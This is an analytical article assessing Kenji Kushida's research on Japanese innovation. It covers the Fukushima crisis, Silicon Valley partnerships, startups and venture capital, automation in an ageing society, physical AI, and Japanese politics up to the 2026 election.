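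Kushida attributed much of the criticism of Kan to the LDP, which used the disaster to win votes. That is a poor explanation for the commission's verdict, because the members listed in the National Diet of Japan's *The official report of The Fukushima Nuclear Accident Independent Investigation Commission* included a seismologist, a doctor, a former ambassador and a former chief prosecutor.

The commission was closer to Kushida on the first part of the defence. According to the summary in beSpacific's *Report*, it called the accident "manmade" and traced it to organisations and regulation rather than to the competence of individuals. The International House of Japan's *10 year Investigation Commission on the Fukushima Nuclear Accident* (2022) adds some support, as it found the same basic problems of crisis management under the DPJ in 2011 and under the LDP during the Covid-19 pandemic.

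Whether Kan saved Japan is harder to settle. During the crisis his government secretly commissioned a worst-case scenario, in which 30 million people around Tokyo might have had to leave. The Japan Times (2021) gives luck, including the wind direction, much of the credit for avoiding this. Kan's supporters point to 15 March, when he went to TEPCO's headquarters, set up a joint response office there and told executives not to abandon the plant. TEPCO denied that it had planned a full withdrawal, and the Diet commission doubted that Kan had prevented one.

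The joint office put officials and company managers in the same building after days of poor communication. Kan's earlier interventions, such as his helicopter visit to the plant on 12 March, are much harder to defend. Kushida makes a good case that someone had to take charge, but a weaker one that Kan's methods did no harm.

### The Silicon Valley–New Japan Project

Kushida's other main project at Stanford was the Silicon Valley–New Japan Project (SV-NJ Project), which aimed to connect large Japanese firms with Silicon Valley and to study how the region's startups, investors and established companies fit together. Shorenstein APARC's *Science and Technology* lists a completed project with this motivation, presumably the same one, dated October 2014 to October 2019.

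The project's largest event was an annual summit, which it organised with the Japanese company Ishin from November 2016. At the third summit, in November 2018, 85 startups met 400 people from 150 Japanese companies, according to the Silicon Valley-New Japan Project. About half of the Japanese participants had flown in from Japan. A Tokyo summit followed in July 2019. The project also ran a competition with Canon and the investment firm DNX Ventures, in which eight teams of Stanford and Berkeley students proposed new uses for images.

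Kushida lectured on the successes of Japanese firms in Silicon Valley and on what he called their "worst practice". He held up Komatsu, a construction machinery maker, as one example. Komatsu wanted people to operate its machines remotely and still feel what the machine was doing, so it worked with Lim Innovations, a startup that makes custom prosthetic limbs. Komatsu presented this work in May 2019 at a Stanford conference that the project held with Mistletoe, a Japanese venture group.

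The attendance figures show that Japanese companies were interested, but not how many lasting partnerships followed. The firms that came to speak were probably those with something good to report.

The Silicon Valley-New Japan Project's *Research and Content* lists publications including working papers on innovation in Japan, an e-book on how Japan governs information and a company guide to the Silicon Valley economy. In a 2016 article, Kushida described Japan's startups as part of a "syncretic 'New Japan'", linking this work to his research with Shimizu.

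### Commoditization, algorithms and AI

A product becomes a commodity when buyers no longer care who made it. Sellers can then compete only on price, and profits fall. Kushida and Zysman argued in a 2013 article for *Japan Spotlight* that digital technology was speeding this up. Companies could divide manufacturing into ever smaller steps and send many abroad, and they could divide services in much the same way. The most profitable position in an industry therefore kept changing, and rich countries had to work out how to stay rich.

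In *The Politics of Commoditization in Global ICT Industries* (2015), Kushida offered a political explanation for the rise of Apple and Google. He had already argued that decisions about NTT isolated Japan's phone makers, and the article took a similar approach to the companies that displaced them. It usefully corrects accounts that credit only good design and engineering. Politics explains less well why Apple and Google won rather than other American firms operating under the same rules.

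In a 2014 BRIE paper, Kushida, Murray, Zysman and Patrick Scaglia, a former Hewlett-Packard executive, advised Europe to build a "distributed" cloud rather than copy the huge central data centres of the American cloud companies. This cloud would do the computing close to the data and the users, under rules that its members shared. Germany and France began a federated project called Gaia-X a few years later, but it has not reduced the American companies' dominance of the European market.

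Kushida's 2016 book in Japanese, *The Impact of the Algorithmic Revolution from Silicon Valley*, introduced business readers to the idea he had developed at Berkeley. It covers financial technology, internet-connected devices, cloud computing and AI. The subtitle refers to what is happening in America and what will happen in Japan, which suggests that Japan will follow the same path some years later.

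His own research gives reasons to doubt that. Uber, the subject of one of his later columns for the Canon Institute, is an example. Japan's taxi rules kept most ordinary drivers from carrying paying passengers until April 2024, and even then the government required taxi companies to manage the service.

The 2018 working paper *Artificial Intelligence: The Algorithmic Revolution Driving the Next Industrial Transformation* predates ChatGPT and other general-purpose language models. In it, Kushida treated AI as a continuation of the algorithmic revolution, which he had expected to leave people the work that was hard to express as rules.

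AI has made this expectation outdated. Machine learning had already weakened it by 2018, because systems could learn from examples instead of written rules. Language models now write, translate and program without such rules, so a task can be automated even if its rules are hard to write.

The market for AI has also changed. In April 2019 Kushida moderated two panels at a Tokyo conference on AI, with entrepreneurs who were applying it to specific problems such as labour shortages and an ageing population. One speaker ran dotData, which was spun off from NEC to automate data science. Businesses then usually needed a separate system for each task, but a single language model can now handle many.

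Kushida's account of how AI spreads has held up better. In talks in Tokyo in 2019, he argued that what AI can do matters less than who does what with it, and that technological revolutions happen when several complementary factors come together. The history of AI supports him. Researchers had the basic method for training neural networks in the 1980s, but it became powerful only after they had fast graphics chips and huge amounts of internet data.

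For the May 2019 conference, the project listed other factors that affect how a technology spreads, including business models, regulation, employment systems, demographics and social norms. The list is useful to a company planning how to use AI. As a theory, it has the same weakness as syncretism, because with so many factors, one of them could be used to explain almost any outcome.

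## Carnegie: startups, ageing and technology policy

In a statement that the Carnegie Endowment published in January 2022, Kushida said he planned to analyze AI and cloud platforms for Washington, build up Carnegie's work on Japan and offer a new account of Japanese innovation. His examples of overlooked collaborations with Silicon Valley included AI in the homes of elderly people and machinery that gives a remote operator a sense of touch.

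He has done most of this. A series on Japanese startups began in August 2022, a long paper on ageing came out in October 2024, and another on industrial policy followed in May 2025. He has only partly kept the promise about AI and the cloud. AI appears throughout these papers, but mainly as something companies buy and use, and cloud platforms get a few paragraphs. He has also written more about party politics than the statement suggested he would.

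### "Innovative Japan, Global Japan"

The Carnegie Endowment groups Kushida's research under the title *Innovative Japan, Global Japan*. It responds to the view that Japan lost the ability to innovate during its "lost decades" and remains closed to the world. It accepts that this view is partly true, but holds that Japan could be a model for other countries in some areas.

Kushida has good evidence that the economy is open. In 2022 Japan's Digital Agency chose Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle to host government systems that Japanese firms had built and run. Kubota, which makes farm machinery, earned more than three times as much abroad that year as at home. But the cloud contracts support only the "global" half of the title. According to the minister responsible, no Japanese service had bid for them. Kushida also makes an exception for immigration, which Japan has kept well below what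 its labour shortage would require.

### Startups alongside large firms

The "Startup Japan" series is about Japan's startup ecosystem, meaning the investors, skilled people, large firms, universities and rules that new high-growth companies depend on. In *How Japan's Startup Ecosystem Grew Alongside Its Large Firms* (2022), Kushida uses Silicon Valley to identify six components of a startup ecosystem: finance, the labour market, ties between universities, government and industry, relations between large and small firms, social attitudes, and services such as specialised law firms. Each depends on the others. For example, a venture capital fund makes most of its money when a startup it backs lists on the stock exchange or a large company buys it, and the fund also needs experienced people who are willing to leave their jobs to join those startups.

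Japan's postwar economy had almost none of this, so Kushida asks how startups managed to grow at all. He argues that they developed largely outside the big companies and only later began to draw money, customers and staff from them. The large firms remain at the centre of the economy. Here Kushida applies the idea of syncretism from his Stanford work to new companies.

Kushida reports in *Japan's Venture Capital Industry* (2022) that venture capital investment rose from 21.9 billion yen in 2012 to 329 billion in 2021. He calls this a fifteenfold increase, but 2012 was the low point. From 2008, when funds invested 33.8 billion yen, the increase was about tenfold, which is still large for a slow-growing economy.

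Kushida considers who does the investing equally important. Independent funds invested 7.4 billion yen in 2012 and 66 billion in 2020, when they accounted for about a third of the total. Their partners share in the profits and can stay with an investment for the fund's life of about ten years. Employees whom a bank or manufacturer assigns to its investment arm typically leave it after three years, before anyone knows whether the startups have succeeded, and gain little if they do. One of the founders Kushida profiles, Isayama Gen, began his career at the Industrial Bank of Japan, earned an MBA at Stanford in 2003 and later left the bank for a Silicon Valley fund. In 2013 he co-founded World Innovation Lab, which managed about $1.9 billion by mid-2022.

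People have moved into startups too. In *The People Powering Japan's Startup Ecosystem* (2023), Kushida argues that Japanese startups can now attract top talent on a scale that was impossible 15 years earlier. The list of Japan's 15 most valuable unlisted startups in *Ready for Prime Time* (2022) fits this claim. Seven had a founder from the University of Tokyo, whose graduates used to go to the ministries and big companies. The most valuable, Preferred Networks, develops machine learning for industry and has worked with Toyota and the robot maker Fanuc. However, a list of successful companies cannot show how many graduates chose startups over safer jobs.

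Japan's startup sector is still small, and it looks especially weak when analysts measure venture capital as a share of GDP. Kushida prefers absolute amounts, by which Japan was ahead of Britain, Germany, France and South Korea from 2009 until 2016. He sees no reason why startups should make up a fixed share of an economy with so many competitive large firms.

This is a fair answer to people who compare every country with the United States. But it fits poorly with the rest of his argument, because he wants startups to supply the flexibility that Japan's large firms lack, and a bigger economy presumably needs more of it. The absolute figures also became less favourable to his case. Britain's market began to grow rapidly in 2016, South Korea's overtook Japan's in 2019 although South Korea's economy is much smaller, and Japan missed most of the worldwide boom of 2020 and 2021. Kushida acknowledges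 this and suggests that closed borders during the pandemic may partly explain it.

The series seems to be incomplete. When Kushida announced it in *Carnegie New Research Article*, he also planned parts on university–industry relations and government support, but Carnegie's page for the theme features neither.

### Ageing and automation

Kushida's most developed argument at Carnegie is that a shortage of workers changes which technologies are worth developing. *Japan's Aging Society as a Technological Opportunity* (2024) gives the full version, but he was already making the argument at Stanford. In Japanese-language slides from December 2019, *課題先進国からグローバルな課題解決先進国へ* ("From a country ahead in problems to one ahead in solving them"), he said that politics in Japan favoured machines that replace workers or give beginners the skills of experts.

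Almost 30 percent of Japan's population was over 65 in 2021. The average taxi driver was about 61 that year, and the average farmer was 68 in 2022. One estimate projected a shortage of 6.4 million workers by 2030. In a country with plenty of workers, people have reason to oppose machines that can do their jobs, but in Japan such a machine may fill a job nobody has applied for. Employers therefore have a reason to buy these machines, and politicians have less reason to obstruct them.

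Kushida distinguishes automation, which he labels AI, from "intelligence augmentation" (IA), which extends what a worker can do. He considers much commercial "AI" to be augmentation, which usually reaches the market sooner because a person still handles the hardest parts. Augmentation can also reduce employment. In a truck convoy, for example, one driver leads two or three driverless trucks, so one person does the work of several.

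His strongest example is construction, where the share of workers aged over 55 rose from 25 to 36 percent between 2002 and 2022, while the share under 29 fell from 19 to just under 12 percent. Learning to cut a hillside to a precise angle with an excavator could take up to ten years, because the operator faces the slope, cannot see it from the side and has to control several joints at once. In 2014 the machinery maker Komatsu introduced an excavator with sensors that makes this cut by itself. The operator places the bucket at the starting point, presses a button and watches for large rocks, a task Komatsu left to people because they spotted rocks more easily than software did. The bulldozers Komatsu introduced a year earlier adjust their own blades and leave a flatter surface than most experienced drivers can.

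Other companies went further towards automation. The builder Obayashi worked with SRI, a Silicon Valley research institute, on a robot to carry materials around building sites. This is harder than warehouse work because the floor plan can change overnight. The robot can use the construction lift at night, which shortens a morning queue that could last more than an hour. Komatsu also hired the startup Skycatch to survey sites with drones, and Kushida writes that a 20-minute flight replaced weeks of measuring. The saving was smaller on a steep cliffside road project that won a government award in 2022, where drones cut five days from a twelve-day survey.

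He believes these products can escape the fate of Japan's mobile phones, which were advanced but sold poorly abroad. Other countries are ageing too, especially South Korea and China, so this time Japan could be "a leader with followers". Komatsu's example supports his view, since the company sells the same machines worldwide. By mid-2021 more than 26,000 sites around the world had used the Skycatch system.

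The evidence from elderly care is much weaker. Kushida describes a robotic seal, a robotic dog and a remote-controlled android that relatives can speak through, but he cites mostly trials and small deployments. In 2013 the government set a target of 50 billion yen for the nursing-care robot market by 2020. It missed the target and replaced it with a goal for the number of robots sold. Kushida says that robots alone will not solve the problem, and in a note he cites *Robots Won't Save Japan* (2023), in which the anthropologist James Wright found that the government laboratories building care robots took little interest in how care homes would use them. Construction and care were both short of labour, but care is harder to automate because lifting or comforting a frail person is different every time, whereas a machine can measure whether a slope is at the correct angle.

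Progress in transport has also been slower than planned. In 2018 the transport ministry proposed commercial truck convoys by 2022, but Kushida reports only tests. Immigration is another uncertainty, because his argument assumes that Japan will keep admitting too few workers. In 2024 the government more than doubled the ceiling on its main visa programme for sectors with labour shortages, to 820,000 people over five years. That would still leave a large shortage of workers, but it weakens the incentive to automate some jobs.

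### The 2026 push into physical AI

"Physical AI" means AI that perceives its surroundings and controls a robot or vehicle without a program for every movement. In July 2026 Fujitsu and Nvidia announced a joint effort with Fanuc, Yaskawa and Kawasaki Heavy Industries, three of Japan's leading robot makers. As Kageyama reported in *'Japan's excellence is a philosophy, a way of life'* (2026), the executives hoped the robots would ease the labour shortage and help look after elderly people living alone, but they did not say when. The government had recently announced a plan for more than 370 trillion yen ($2.3 trillion) of public and private investment in technologies including physical AI by 2040.

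Kushida's account of why Japan would want such machines has therefore held up well, but it is less clear who will profit from them. In June 2026, Makoto Shiono argued in the Institute of Geoeconomics' *Japan's manufacturing sector and the race for physical AI* that the value is moving from the robot to the large AI model that controls it. Most companies able to build such models are American or Chinese, and Japan has less computing power and risk capital and fewer researchers. Nissan's work on automated driving illustrates the problem. The company tested a driverless taxi service with a Japanese partner in 2018, which Kushida gives as an example of Japanese progress, but in 2025 it demonstrated automated driving in central Tokyo with software from Wayve, a British company.

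Kushida's earlier work with Zysman on the cloud would lead us to expect this, because they expected profits to move from hardware to software. In the ageing paper he accepts that foreign companies may collect data and sell solutions in Japan. His argument therefore holds if "leader" means the country that uses the technology first, but it is much weaker if "leader" means the country that earns the most from it.

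Shiono thinks that Japanese robot makers will probably keep their advantage in fast, precise factory work for now, and that their operating data might help them move into software. He also expects some of them to focus on making robots easier to instruct, for example in ordinary language, which would be augmentation in Kushida's sense. But the dividing line is moving, because a model that works in unfamiliar surroundings can take over jobs like watching for rocks.

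### Defence, disasters and demographics

*Japan's Three D's (Defense, Disaster Management, and Demographics)* (2025) is Kushida's most direct policy advice. Shigeru Ishiba, then prime minister, favoured all three subjects. Kushida recommends that the government support startups in these fields by buying from them and holding contests, in addition to providing the usual subsidies and investment funds.

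His model is the early American chip industry. The US military bought from new companies when it needed their products urgently, and its orders let them expand production and cut prices. A microchip for the Minuteman missile cost $50 in 1962 and $2 by 1968. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, used contests instead, holding races for driverless vehicles in 2004 and 2005. The prize money mattered less than the people the races brought together, some of whom later led driverless-vehicle work at Google and at startups.

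Defence has the most new money. Japan planned to raise its defence budget from about 5.4 trillion yen in 2022 to about 11 trillion in 2027, or 2 percent of GDP. In disaster management, Kushida looks for equipment that is also useful in normal times. The startup WOTA makes small water-recycling units that could serve an earthquake zone or a remote village whose pipes are too expensive to maintain. His approach to demographics depends on local politicians. A mayor adopts a technology, takes responsibility if it fails and wins re-election if it works. Other mayors then copy it, and the larger market attracts investors.

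This is plausible, but the paper's examples are all successes, and it doesn't compare them with contests or contracts that led nowhere. The American military was also a far larger customer than Japan's will be, even after the increase. Kushida admits that the defence ministry's purchasing rules suit big, slow-moving suppliers, so the field with the most money may be among the hardest for startups to enter. The money is also uncertain. Sanae Takaichi, who became prime minister in October 2025, faced fiscal obstacles to her defence plans, according to *Takaichi's Security Agenda After the Landslide Election* (Takenaka, 2026).

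He argues that nobody should judge emergency equipment by whether the money could have been used more efficiently elsewhere, because the best outcome is never to need it. This argument also has a gap, because a government can still compare how many lives or buildings different precautions are likely to save. Without that comparison, almost any purchase from a startup could be justified as disaster preparedness.

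### J-SV and corporate support

Kushida also runs the Japan–Silicon Valley Innovation Initiative (J-SV), which resembles his earlier project at Stanford. The initiative helps Japanese companies make use of Silicon Valley and raises their profile there. He leads most of its monthly study sessions, which are held in Japanese, either online or in a hybrid format. Members also meet informally in Silicon Valley and about once a year in Japan, and share what they have learned in areas where they do not compete. A related series, "Silicon Valley Revisited", explains the region to foreign officials and companies as American opinion of it has become more critical.

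The Carnegie Endowment states on its page for Kushida's research that J-SV "relies on corporate support", but does not name the companies there. Carnegie's annual reports list donors by size of gift, without showing which projects they paid for. Kushida's profile at Macro Advisory Partners does not name his advisory clients either.

Kushida's contacts may affect which subjects and examples he chooses, though there is no evidence that a sponsor or client has influenced his conclusions. His papers describe many successful partnerships between large Japanese firms and Silicon Valley, which J-SV exists to promote, and few failed ones. He cites a Carnegie event for Komatsu's results. The independent funds he profiles include Globis, whose founder started the G1 gatherings, and Kushida belongs to the G1 Next Generation Leaders. These contacts give him information that an outsider would struggle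 to get, but readers could judge his work better if Carnegie named J-SV's supporters beside it.

### AI, chips and relations with the United States

Kushida's position on AI has changed little since he joined Carnegie. In *How Japan's Extreme Demographics are Shaping Technological Trajectories*, from a June 2023 conference, he said Japan had not been a major source of digital breakthroughs but could influence the direction of AI by putting it to use. In October 2025 he again assigned the United States the role of developing generative AI and Japan the role of deploying AI in industry. He recommended that the government remove unnecessary rules and strengthen those that help competition in AI, automated driving and remote operation. No writing by him on AI safety or catastrophic risk was found.

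His writing on semiconductors is mostly historical, as in the Three D's paper. RIETI's *Chips in Japan* contrasts the two main parts of Japan's current policy. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC has built plants in Kumamoto with Sony, Denso and Toyota as co-investors and more than $8 billion in subsidies. Rapidus, a state-backed company in Hokkaido, is trying to skip several generations of technology and make the most advanced chips itself. A search found no statement by Kushida on Rapidus. His belief that Japan is better at improving technologies than at inventing them seems to favour the Kumamoto plants, but this is an inference.

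He has followed technology ties with the United States more closely. In *Commentary from Carnegie*, he highlighted Japan's startup diplomacy during the Asia-Pacific summit week in California in November 2023, when a minister opened a campus for Japanese startups in Palo Alto. By April 2025 his tone was more worried. Kushida (2025) shared a commentary on Bluesky titled "Japan Is Trying to Be a Model Partner. Trump Is Pushing It Away." That August he proposed that Japan and South Korea work together on technology for shared problems such as ageing.

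### Japanese politics and the Takaichi government

Prime Minister Ishiba announced his resignation on 7 September 2025, after the LDP lost its majority in both houses of parliament. Later that month, Kushida surveyed the problems facing Ishiba's successor in *What Awaits Japan's Next Prime Minister*. On Bluesky, he described the article as an attempt to fill the space between quick news commentary and slow academic work.

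The LDP chose Takaichi as its leader in October, and within a week Komeito, its partner of 26 years, left the coalition. In *Is Takaichi Japan's Future?* (2025), published on 10 October, Kushida wrote that the LDP had picked her "out of desperation" to win back conservative voters. He called many of her past positions far-right and worried about relations with South Korea. The LDP held 196 of the 465 seats in the lower house, so she was not certain to become prime minister.

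Kushida also criticised Takaichi's economic plans. She presented herself as the heir of Shinzo Abe and promised heavy spending and loose monetary policy, but Abe had designed that programme for falling prices, and voters in 2025 were angry about rising ones. Kushida urged her to copy a less famous part of Abe's programme, the annual lists of 100 to 150 reform targets. The government met about 40 percent of these targets, revised 25 percent and quietly dropped the rest. Kushida concedes that many were easy, but argues that officials and investors could learn from them what the government wanted.

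Takaichi did become prime minister that month, and Kushida gave an interview to PBS NewsHour just before she met President Trump. She called an early election in February 2026. Hayashi's *Japan's Snap Election* (2026) reports that the LDP won 316 seats, the biggest victory in postwar Japan. The LDP and its new partner, the Japan Innovation Party, won 354 seats together.

Kushida had asked whether the LDP would lose the centre by leaning to the right. Doing so did not hurt the party in that election, at least. He had also expected the lack of a majority to make reform difficult. The government now has a large majority, so it has fewer excuses for avoiding the reforms he recommended. His warning about inflation does not depend on the number of seats. Two searches found no commentary by him from 2026, so his view of the result is unknown.
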